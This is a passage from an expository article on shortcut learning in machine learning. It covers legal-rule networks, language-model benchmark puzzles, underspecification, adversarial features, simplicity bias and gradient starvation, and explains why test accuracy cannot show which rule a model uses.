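The networks with one and two hidden layers scored 100 per cent on every test when the training set had 5,000 cases. However, only 1,024 different cases are possible, and Steging and colleagues point out that a simple lookup table would do as well with all of them available.

### Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights

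In 2023, the same group trained networks on a larger piece of real law, Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to a fair trial (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*). Other researchers, with the help of legal experts, had already set out the article as a hierarchy with 32 yes-or-no factors at the bottom. These factors determine five issues, and a violation exists only if all five are true.

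Steging and colleagues generated 5,000 artificial training cases from this hierarchy, half of them violations. For each issue, they then built a test set in which the other four issues were always true. The table gives Matthews correlation coefficients multiplied by 100, averaged over 100 runs. The "tailored" networks trained on 5,000 cases, and each case without a violation failed on only one issue.

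| Test set | Original networks | Tailored networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Issue 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

The shortfall here is mild. On a balanced test set, a coefficient of 93 corresponds to an accuracy of about 96.5 per cent, whereas the benefit networks did no better than chance on distance. Steging and colleagues attribute the differences between the issues to complexity. Issue 1 depends on a single factor, issues 2 and 4 each require three factors to be true together, and issues 3 and 5 have more complicated structures. Tailored training removed most of the shortfall and also improved the ordinary score, which it had not done for the benefit networks.

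Real legal datasets are often small and contain mistakes and gaps, so the researchers simulated each defect separately. They varied the training set from 10 to 40,000 cases. Both kinds of network improved with more data, on the ordinary test and on every issue. The tailored networks always performed better, and their advantage was largest when data was scarce.

The researchers created inconsistent cases by reversing a share of all the factors without changing the verdicts. The tailored networks did better on the ordinary test until that share approached 30 per cent, or about ten wrong factors per case. On the tests for separate issues, they generally did better up to about 40 per cent. The researchers imitated missing facts by replacing factors with 0.5, halfway between no and yes. Scores fell as more facts were removed, but the tailored networks remained better until no facts were left.

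These defects are simpler than those in real cases. Steging and colleagues acknowledge that reversing the verdicts, or groups of related factors, might be more realistic. They add that the facts missing from a real case should mostly be irrelevant, whereas their program removed facts at random. The researchers also used the full rule to generate the tailored cases before adding defects, so someone with a few hundred real judgments could not produce such cases without knowing that rule.

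### Partly known rules and real cases

All these experiments use artificial cases generated from rules that the researchers could write out in full. Steging and colleagues concede that a program applying the Article 6 hierarchy directly would be more accurate than their networks and easier to explain. Hunter raised a similar objection to training on hypothetical cases. If the method worked only with a complete rule, it would help researchers study how networks learn but would be of little use to anyone who needs a network because no such rule exists.

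This method can also be used for subjects without a complete rule, where Steging advises researchers to "test what you do know". Suppose an official knows the pension age but not the other conditions for a benefit. A correctly granted claim must satisfy all the conditions, including those the official does not know. If the official changes the claimant's age to 30, the right answer becomes a refusal, and the altered claim tests the age condition by itself. Refused claims are less useful because correcting one fault may leave others that nobody has noticed.

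The networks in these experiments are also tiny, with fewer than 40 hidden units. A known rule can be just as useful for testing a large language model, whose developers rarely disclose its training data. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) generates puzzles about witnesses who accuse each other of lying. The model should believe a witness unless another believable witness calls that person a liar. If Alice reports that the train is late and Bob calls her a liar, the model should not believe Alice. If Charlie then calls Bob a liar, it should believe her. In a simple chain like this, the model should believe Alice whenever the number of witnesses is odd.

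The study tested seven models from 2024. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved chains of two witnesses but did badly on longer chains with an even number of witnesses, where it tended to accept the first witness's statement. The researchers could see this because they scored odd and even chains separately, whereas the model's overall accuracy of 72 per cent would not have revealed it. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview made no mistakes on the 75 chains it received, so even then not all language models had this fault.

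The puzzles became harder when several witnesses accused the first one, each at the head of a separate chain. The answer was yes in only 8.85 per cent of these, so a program that always answered no would score 91.15 per cent. All six models that were given the whole test scored lower, and the best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 86.81 per cent. GPT-4o was right on about 95 per cent of the puzzles with the answer yes and 48 per cent of those with the answer no. It mostly erred by answering yes when the first witness was lying, so a shortcut to the answer no does not explain the models' low scores.

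In real judgments, unlike generated cases, the correct answer may be uncertain. The European Court of Human Rights decides most cases in a Chamber of seven judges, and a few go on to the Grand Chamber, which may disagree. In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) trained a language model on the facts of Article 6 cases. They treated only the Grand Chamber's decisions as certain and compared nine ways of handling the other cases, such as keeping the Chamber's verdict, using the judges' individual votes or leaving the case out.

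On 34 Grand Chamber test cases, the average Matthews coefficients, again multiplied by 100, ranged from −6 to 23 depending on the method. Models trained on the Chamber's own verdicts scored 14 on Chamber cases and −5 on Grand Chamber cases. There were too few test cases, and the differences between runs were too large, to rank the methods. But none of the models came close to passing the first step of the procedure, which requires enough accuracy to make a model's rationale worth examining.

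Models can score higher on real judgments because the text contains the verdict. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) criticises the many studies that "predict" a verdict from the text of the final judgment. The few studies that predict outcomes in advance report much lower accuracy.

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such clues in 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Their models received short summaries written by a language model that was told to leave out the outcome, but some clues remained. One of their models used 5,000 three-word phrases, and another language model marked 200 of these as likely to give the result away, including "respondents failed to". A classifier trained on these 200 phrases alone predicted outcomes better than law PhD students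 who read the same summaries.

Removing the phrases before training barely lowered the main model's score, so the remaining words also predict the outcome. This does not show whether they do so for legally relevant reasons, and the tribunal's law is not a short list of yes-or-no conditions from which someone could generate test cases to check this. The list of suspect phrases is also rough. When a law professor and a PhD candidate independently checked a sample of 30, they agreed with each other on 73 per cent, and the professor agreed with the language model on only 53 per cent.

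## Why accuracy cannot separate rules that agree on the test data

Bench-Capon's networks scored about 99 per cent while ignoring two of the six conditions for the benefit. The scores failed to reveal this for a reason that applies to any classifier:

1. Accuracy depends only on the model's answers to the cases in the test set.
2. Two different rules can give the same answers to all of those cases.
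3. When the test cases have the same distribution as the training cases, a shortcut often gives the same answers as the intended rule on nearly all of them.
4. Therefore, high accuracy on such a test does not by itself show which of the two rules the model uses.

The first premise follows from the definition of accuracy. The second is a matter of logic, since two rules can agree on every test case and differ on others. Only a test set containing every possible input would rule this out. Such a test is feasible for the 1,024 cases of the Dutch tort rule but not for photographs.

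Most of the argument depends on the third premise, which is an empirical claim. If shortcuts usually failed on a fifth of the test cases, developers would notice them.

Accuracy still provides some evidence about which rule a model uses. A high score rules out the rules that would have scored badly, but it does not distinguish among the others. Bench-Capon's networks scored 99 per cent, for example, so they were not applying the spouse condition alone, which would have scored about 79 per cent. A low score on correctly labelled cases shows that a model is not following the intended rule.

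### How far apart two scores can be

Take two rules, f and g, and let e be the share of cases on which they give different answers, in the population that supplies the test set. On all other cases they are right together or wrong together. Their accuracies can therefore differ by at most e:

|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ e.

If two rules disagree on a fraction e of cases, a random test set of n cases contains about n × e such cases, and only those can distinguish the rules.

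Suppose that the intended rule f and a shortcut g disagree on a proportion e = 1 per cent of cases, and that n is 2,000, the size of Bench-Capon's test set. The rules then disagree on about 20 test cases. If all the labels are correct, the intended rule scores 100 per cent and the shortcut about 99. A model that follows the intended rule but gets 20 unrelated hard cases wrong also scores 99 per cent. The score does not show whether the 20 errors have anything in common. In a test set of 200,000 cases, the rules would disagree on about 2,000, but the shortcut would still score about 99 per cent.

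Two rules can also have the same accuracy but disagree often, if they make their errors on different cases. Two classifiers that both score 76 per cent are each wrong on 24 per cent of the cases, so they could disagree on as many as 48 per cent.

A perfect score is stronger evidence, but it also has a limit. If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score is given by

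(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a model makes no errors on 2,000 test cases, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 0.15 per cent. A shortcut that fails on one case in 1,000 is within that bound, and it has a 13.5 per cent chance of making no errors on the test.

The bound applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. If a model recognises cows by the grass around them, and one in 1,000 test photographs shows a cow on a beach, its error rate would be 0.1 per cent. At a seaside farm where 300 photographs in 1,000 show cows on sand, it would be 30 per cent. The original test cannot predict this figure, which depends on how often the two rules disagree at the farm.

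### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables to predict an outcome. Many of the resulting models usually come within 1 per cent of the lowest error, and each implies that a different set of variables matters. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data with different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Rudin (2025) notes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that a modeller faced with many equally good models cannot determine which one generated the data.

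Models with different formulas might still give the same answers in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) investigates whether they do. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on a test set from the same distribution as the training data.

One of their examples is an epidemic forecast with two unknown numbers. In the standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D is the number of days they remain infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln(βD))/(βD),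 which is 30 per cent for the first pair and 1.5 per cent for the second.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same deep network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights. They checked that the copies scored nearly the same on an ordinary test. Then they ran stress tests on the copies, which measure how a model responds to a particular change in its inputs.

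The first models tested classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. ResNet-50 is a standard image classifier, and BiT is a larger one also trained on a much bigger collection. Some stress tests used distorted versions of the ImageNet test photographs. Another used ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

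| Test | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Scores on pixelated images varied more than 20 times as much between copies of ResNet-50 as ordinary scores did. A copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on the distorted images. For BiT, ordinary scores predicted ObjectNet scores better, with a rank correlation of 0.47. BiT scored higher than ResNet-50 on every test in the table, so a large difference in accuracy between two designs can indicate a difference in robustness.

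Copies with the same accuracy made different mistakes, even on ordinary photographs. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16 per cent of the ordinary test images and 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images.

In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of the language model BERT from different seeds, then trained 20 versions of each to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. The researchers then tested them on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, one of them identified by occupation. The wording determined the answer, but a model could also guess from the pronoun's gender and the usual gender of people in that occupation. The correlation between the models' gender preferences and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. This correlation was almost unrelated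 to accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.08), so a developer could not have used the test scores to choose a model that relied less on the stereotype.

Ten copies of a program that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test. There were only 287 such images, against 3,712 in the ordinary test, but the researchers' analysis suggests that the smaller sample does not explain the greater variation (p = 0.007).

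Comparing retrained copies of a model will not reveal every shortcut. In one set of skin photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they thought were cancerous. The most accurate rule for such photographs uses the marks, so every copy is likely to learn it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, as opposed to underspecification. Agreement between copies is therefore only weak evidence that they use the intended rule.

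Underspecification also makes it harder to say which of two methods is better. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) treats it as extra variance in the scores of medical-imaging models. With a modest amount of this variance, claims that one model beats another by about 1 per cent were highly likely to be false, however large the test set.

In a more recent experiment, the shortcut and the intended rule agreed on every ordinary case. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, made images of three handwritten digits. If the first digit was below 5, it selected the left one of the other two; otherwise, it selected the right one. The label was 1 if the selected digit was 5 or more. Digits of 5 or more were reddish and smaller ones greenish, so a rule that used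 only colour gave the same labels as one that used shape.

Networks trained on up to 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited one digit in an image, the networks disagreed with the shape rule 26 per cent of the time. The colour rule disagrees with the shape rule equally often, so the researchers conclude that the networks had learned the colour rule. When one digit in ten had a random colour, networks with enough training data got only 3 per cent of the edited images wrong.

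Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that more data of the original kind could not have solved the problem. Suppose two rules fit all the data but disagree on a share d of the edited images. A learner produces the same model whichever rule is true. That model must differ from at least one rule on every image where the two disagree, so its error rates under the two rules add up to at least d. It is therefore wrong on at least d/2 of the edited images under one of the rules. Here d is 26 per cent, so that error rate is at least 13 per cent.

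### Whether reliable answers are enough

Even if accuracy cannot show which rule a model uses, one can doubt that this matters. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a plausible theory of how cancer recurs implied that they should remove as much tissue as possible. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. In medicine, a tested result is often more dependable than its explanation, and a patient may reasonably choose an accurate program that nobody understands over a less accurate one with a clear rationale. Breiman advised aiming for predictive accuracy first and then trying to understand it.

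Computational reliabilism, a position in philosophy, supports part of this objection. It holds that people are justified in believing a program's output if the program is reliable, even if nobody can follow its internal steps. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* applies this to medical AI, but adds that a result's reliability is not enough to justify a physician in acting on it.

Reliabilists also deny that a high score establishes reliability. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces, using about 1,850 identity photographs. Its AUC was 0.954, meaning that it ranked a random criminal above a random non-criminal about 95 per cent of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels to check for overfitting, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent. This was evidence that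 the first network had found a real pattern in the photographs, but not that the pattern had anything to do with crime. Durán concludes that facial traits gave them no justification for believing that someone is a criminal. In his account, reliability also depends on factors such as expert knowledge and sound research practice.

A model's accuracy for one use may not carry over to another. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a network that predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than the alternatives, and predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. That was correct under existing care, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. Using the same predictions to decide who needed intensive care would have put those patients in danger. High accuracy is therefore enough to justify relying on a model when someone has tested it on the exact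 decision it will make and conditions stay the same.

In law, as Bench-Capon wrote, "it is not enough to perform well, the performance must also be justified." A claimant who is refused a benefit can ask which condition she did not meet. If a network ignores some of the conditions, its answers cannot supply the reason, even when they are correct.

### Whether the intended rule is only a preference

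A feature that people did not intend a model to use may still carry real information. The best evidence comes from adversarial examples, inputs with tiny deliberate changes that make a model give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues chose a new class for each photograph in a training set, at random in one version. They altered the photograph's pixels very slightly until an existing classifier assigned it to the new class, then labelled it with that class. A person would still see a dog in a picture labelled "cat" and think the label was a mistake.

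A new classifier trained only on these pictures still achieved good accuracy on unaltered photographs, so the barely visible patterns that had changed the prediction from "dog" to "cat" must also help to identify real cats. Ilyas and colleagues point out that training favours any feature that correlates with the label, and that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes their interpretation.

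*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) argues that a predictive feature can be either a real property of an object or an artefact of how someone observes it. A lens flare in a photograph helps to locate the light source, but the camera produces it. By contrast, some birds have plumage colours that humans cannot distinguish, but these are real properties that other birds can see. Whether a feature counts as an artefact can also depend on the purpose. Lens flares are usually a defect, but the director J. J. Abrams deliberately put them in a *Star Trek* film.

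This is a good reason not to assume that the human rule is always better. Geirhos and colleagues likewise note that in medicine the aim may be to improve on human performance. But whether or not the human rule is better, accuracy does not show which rule a model uses. People who would welcome an unfamiliar rule need to know this as much as those who would reject it. They also need to know whether the feature will keep predicting the label elsewhere. Buckner suggests checking whether different kinds of model find the same feature and whether changing the feature changes the outcome in the world, neither of which an accuracy score measures.

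Some tasks also require a particular rule. People could reasonably sort stars and moons by position, but an official who awards pensions has to apply the pension age in the statute.

### Whether people would do any better

People take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a student who learns a history chapter by rote and does better in a multiple-choice exam than a classmate who understands the subject. Buckner describes an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which slightly altered photographs misled people who had only a short time to look. If a model fails a test that people would also fail under the same conditions, the failure is little evidence of a weakness specific to machines.

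Some comparisons between models and people are also unfair because the two are doing different tasks. Image classifiers often give confident labels to patterns that look meaningless to people. Zhou and Firestone showed such patterns to volunteers and asked which labels a computer would choose. For most of the images, the volunteers guessed correctly more often than chance. According to Buckner, the volunteers could distinguish what a pattern looks like from what it is, but nobody had trained the classifiers to do this. He adds that such artificial images often have no correct label.

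These are good reasons to design tests carefully. A tester should be able to say why the expected answer is right, and should give people and machines the same task before comparing them. But these reasons do not make accuracy good evidence of a model's rationale. The student who learned by rote shows that a high mark is weak evidence of understanding in people too. An unfair test can also still be informative. The network that sorted stars and moons can hardly be blamed for using position, but anyone relying on it would still need to know that it did.

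### Whether any other test escapes the problem

Every alternative to an ordinary test also produces a score on some set of cases, and many rules will fit those cases too. Buckner relates this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". Likewise, no finite test can exclude every rule that differs from the intended one somewhere outside the test.

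A test can, however, rule out a particular alternative to the intended rule. Suppose a tester suspects that a model uses colour instead of shape, and builds 20 yes-or-no cases on which the two rules give opposite answers. A model that uses shape gets all 20 right, and one that uses colour gets all 20 wrong. The ordinary test set of 2,000 cases in the earlier example also contained about 20 such cases, but they changed the score by only one percentage point. Even the 20 chosen cases cannot rule out a third rule that gives the same answers as shape on all of them.

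Khanzadeh and colleagues automated this kind of elimination. Their program starts with all the candidate rules that fit the observed images. It finds an edit on which two of them disagree, runs the network on the edited image, and discards the candidates that did not predict the network's answer. It repeats this until the remaining candidates agree, within a small tolerance, on every permitted edit up to a chosen size. If the true rule was among the original candidates, those that remain correctly predict the network's answers to all of those edits, including untested ones.

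In the main setting, the program needed an average of 13.6 edits per image. The guarantee held in all 1,728 runs in which the true rule was among the candidates. The researchers also built three networks in which the signal bypassed a component that every candidate rule relied on. When the permitted edits included setting that component directly, up to 97 per cent of the runs ended with a false guarantee. The program missed these errors because it only tried edits on which the candidates disagreed, and every candidate was wrong about this component in the same way. Twenty more edits chosen at random exposed 69 per cent of the false guarantees.

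## How shortcuts enter the data and why training adopts them

A model can learn a shortcut only if its training data contain something that predicts the label almost as well as the intended rule. Even then, the model could have learned the intended rule instead, so how training works is part of why it learned the shortcut.

### Where cues come from

Some cues come from the way people collect cases. If most pneumonia scans in a dataset come from one hospital, that hospital's markings predict pneumonia. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) traces spurious correlations to a factor that carries information about both the feature and the label. Here the factor is the hospital, which determines the markings and affects the chance that the patient is ill.

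Other cues come from the people who write or label the cases. SNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote sentences for it, and their habits made words such as "nobody", "cat" and "sleeping" signs of a contradiction. Negation words also predict contradiction in crowdsourced pairs, but *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* notes that they do not do so in text produced under more natural conditions.

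A third kind of cue is a real regularity rather than a mistake in collecting the data. Cows, for example, usually do stand on grass. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled a green hillside without any animals as a herd of grazing sheep. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but they do much better than networks when that context is missing.

The source of a cue affects what can remove it. Collecting scans from more hospitals can weaken a hospital cue, and better instructions can change what crowd workers write. But a cue that reflects a real regularity will appear in any representative sample, however large.

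### Whether every single-word correlation is an artefact

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in language understanding every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually accompanies praise, but it can also follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader would not judge a review by it alone. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means that each must be equally likely among the texts that contain any given word.

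They accept that the word "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews, but they are concerned with data for testing or teaching language understanding.

To show how human bias creates such correlations, they imagine a word that is equally common in positive and negative texts. Someone assembling a dataset discards each negative text containing the word with probability r and draws another text instead. For every positive text with the word, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the positive share is

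1/(1 + (1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r).

This is 50 per cent without bias and 67 per cent if r is one half. The formula does not include the number of texts, so collecting more of them in the same way does not change the correlation. Gardner and colleagues offer this as an approximation of how bias affects a dataset, not as a description of how people think.

Their test for artefacts compares a word's observed share of one label, p̂, with the share p₀ expected if the word were uninformative. If the word occurs n times, the test statistic is

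z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

Suppose there are two labels and 55 per cent of a word's occurrences are in positive texts. With 100 occurrences, z is 1, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 occurrences, z is 10. More artefacts are therefore detectable in larger datasets, even if no word becomes more predictive.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to about 28,000 words in SNLI, with a strict threshold to account for the number of words tested. A very large number of words exceeded it, including common ones such as "for" and "to" that correlate only slightly with a label. They then gave single words to ALBERT, a language model trained on SNLI. For each label, the 50 words with the highest z raised the label's predicted probability by 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points more than the 50 with the lowest. Single words are unnatural inputs, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect in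 full sentences may differ.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that whether a word predicts the label is a separate question from whether changing the word would change the label. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged. If half of all positive sentences and half of all negative ones contain a negation, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, but adding or removing either one can reverse it.

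Gardner's test would find an artefact in the first case and none in the second. It would also flag "delicious" whenever negation occurs less than half the time, which is usually the case. Eisenstein expects texts in which no word predicts the label to be extremely rare, and concludes that finding the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the subject. For example, a person has to know that the actors' names should not decide the sentiment of a film review. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that are relevant but not enough to determine it.

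Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for finding spurious cues. "Delicious" helps make a review positive and "pizza" does not, so only "pizza" is spurious. But Gardner and colleagues are right that a relevant word can also mislead. A model that relied on "delicious" alone would still be using a shortcut, because it would misread "not delicious".

### The limits of balancing

If single words predict labels, one remedy is to balance the dataset until they no longer do. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows that shortcuts can remain, using a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it may then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

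Balancing the pairs as well would make each pair occur equally often with both labels, leaving nothing to learn from these phrases. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky do not know whether any intermediate degree of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps enough of the other correlations.

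They also doubt that it would be desirable. A person asked to name the US president, with no date given, will name the current one. This default is sometimes wrong, but a model needs many such defaults to understand ordinary language. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think models should not use as defaults.

Dataset makers have often balanced their data by deleting examples that an existing model gets right easily. Later models still did well on the remaining examples. On HellaSWAG, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the best score rose from 47 to 93 per cent within about two years. Schwartz and Stanovsky suspect that larger models pick up subtler correlations, though a higher score could also reflect better understanding. They accept that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can help models generalise.

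### A preference for simple features

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied what networks do when two features each predict the label. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as that feature allows. The simplest features need only one piece, a single threshold. A feature whose values alternate between the two classes in seven bands needs six pieces.

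In their main image experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify the pictures perfectly. Shuffling the photographs among the test pictures did not change the networks' answers, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The networks had ignored the photographs, although one of them reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on photographs alone.

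The preference for simple features persisted even when it lowered accuracy. Shah and colleagues built a dataset with one simple feature that could give 95 per cent accuracy and many harder, seven-band features that could each give 100 per cent. Networks trained on all the features used only the simple one and scored about 95 per cent. When the simple feature was removed, the same kind of network learned the harder ones and scored 100 per cent. An ordinary test can reveal this kind of loss only to someone who knows that a higher score is possible.

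These features are artificial, and real images rarely divide neatly into a simple part and a complex one. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier work relied on such datasets because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They provide such a definition for networks with one hidden layer and show that these networks have a simplicity bias.

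### The first steps of training

Training adjusts a model's weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit the labels. The gradient gives the direction and size of each adjustment. An invented example shows how training can favor one cue early on.

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the model's output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the intended feature and x₂ is the cue. The logistic loss on one case is ln(1 + e^(−y × output)). If both weights start at zero, the first step changes each weight in proportion to half the mean product of its feature and the label:

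½ × mean(y × x).

The intended feature has size 1 and always matches the sign of the label. The cue has size 3 and matches the sign of the label in 95 per cent of cases.

| | Intended feature | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Mean product with the label | 1 | 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7 |
| Weight after one step of size 1 | 0.5 | 1.35 |
| Contribution to the output | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1.35 × 3 = 4.05 |

The cue now contributes 8.1 times as much to the output as the intended feature. The cue's relative size multiplies this ratio twice, once through the gradient and once through the output, while its errors reduce the ratio by only a tenth. The model follows the cue whenever the two disagree, so it is correct only when the cue is, which is 95 per cent of the time.

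At the second step, the gradient on the intended feature drops from 0.5 to about 0.06. The model is already confident and right on 95 per cent of the cases, so those cases have almost no effect on the weights. The other 5 per cent now account for most of the gradient and lower the cue's weight. After a little over 20 steps of the same size, this model classifies every case correctly. It recovers because the intended feature is perfectly reliable and as easy to use as the cue.

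Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call this early effect of unequal numbers a statistical skew. In their analysis, a cue of size B that is right with probability p receives an initial push proportional to (2p − 1)B. They prove that, for a class of simple tasks, the cue's contribution relative to the intended feature's then shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time.

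To isolate this effect in neural networks, researchers made two copies of every training image, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then duplicated the first kind until it outnumbered the second by ten to one. The duplicates added no new information, but networks trained on this set relied more on the cue than networks trained on the balanced set.

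### Gradient starvation

The drop in the gradient on the intended feature is an example of gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) analyses this effect for cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, whose two-class form is logistic loss. Once a model can classify a case confidently from one feature, that case provides little gradient for learning any other.

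They illustrate this with two classes of points in a plane. At first no straight line separated the classes, and a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift in the points made a straight boundary possible, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, even though the boundary then ran very close to some points. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and applying several standard remedies for overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

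Their best-known test uses coloured handwritten digits, which a network must sort into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that recognised every digit could score only 75 per cent. Colour matched the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the training images but only 10 per cent of the test images. An ordinary network scored 91.1 per cent in training and 23.7 per cent on the test. The same kind of network scored 73 per cent on both when the digits were grey. Because colour predicted the training labels better than digit shape did, any method that maximised training accuracy would have used it. Shah's experiment is stronger evidence of a preference for simple features, because there the harder features were more reliable.

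Pezeshki and colleagues raised the test score to 68.4 per cent by penalising large outputs, which kept the network from becoming too confident from colour alone. The network still learned the colours, but also learned the shapes. They chose the strength of the penalty using the test conditions, which a developer could not do without suspecting the colour cue.

They compare the problem to learning chess from a book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A learner who follows the arrows has no reason to learn chess, even though the book contains everything needed to learn it. Starvation can also be useful, because ignoring weaker features may prevent overfitting if the dominant feature keeps predicting the label.

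### When a cue makes the exceptions cheaper to learn

Starvation slows the learning of the intended feature. Nagarajan and colleagues also found a reason why a model would use a cue even if training were not stopped early. They considered a max-margin classifier, which separates the training cases while keeping the nearest ones as far as possible from the boundary. This is equivalent to separating the cases by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights.

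In experiments with handwritten digits, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate the classes grew with the number of images. Suppose most cows are on grass and most camels are on sand. A classifier that uses only the animals' shapes needs weights large enough to separate all the photographs. If it uses the background for most photographs, it needs the shapes only for the few exceptions, so the weights can be smaller. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in the required weights a geometric skew. The max-margin classifier keeps its weights as small as possible, so it uses both shape and background. It can therefore classify every training image correctly, including the cows on sand, and still misclassify new images of cows on sand.

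A cue can reduce accuracy even if it does not correlate with the label. In another of their experiments, most pictures of cats and dogs were tinted blue and a minority green, in the same proportions for both animals. When every test picture was greenish, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They attribute this to a less visible correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels.

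### Predictive features and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that the earlier experiments often changed together. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input. In the invented example, the cue is less predictive than the intended feature but more available, because it is larger.

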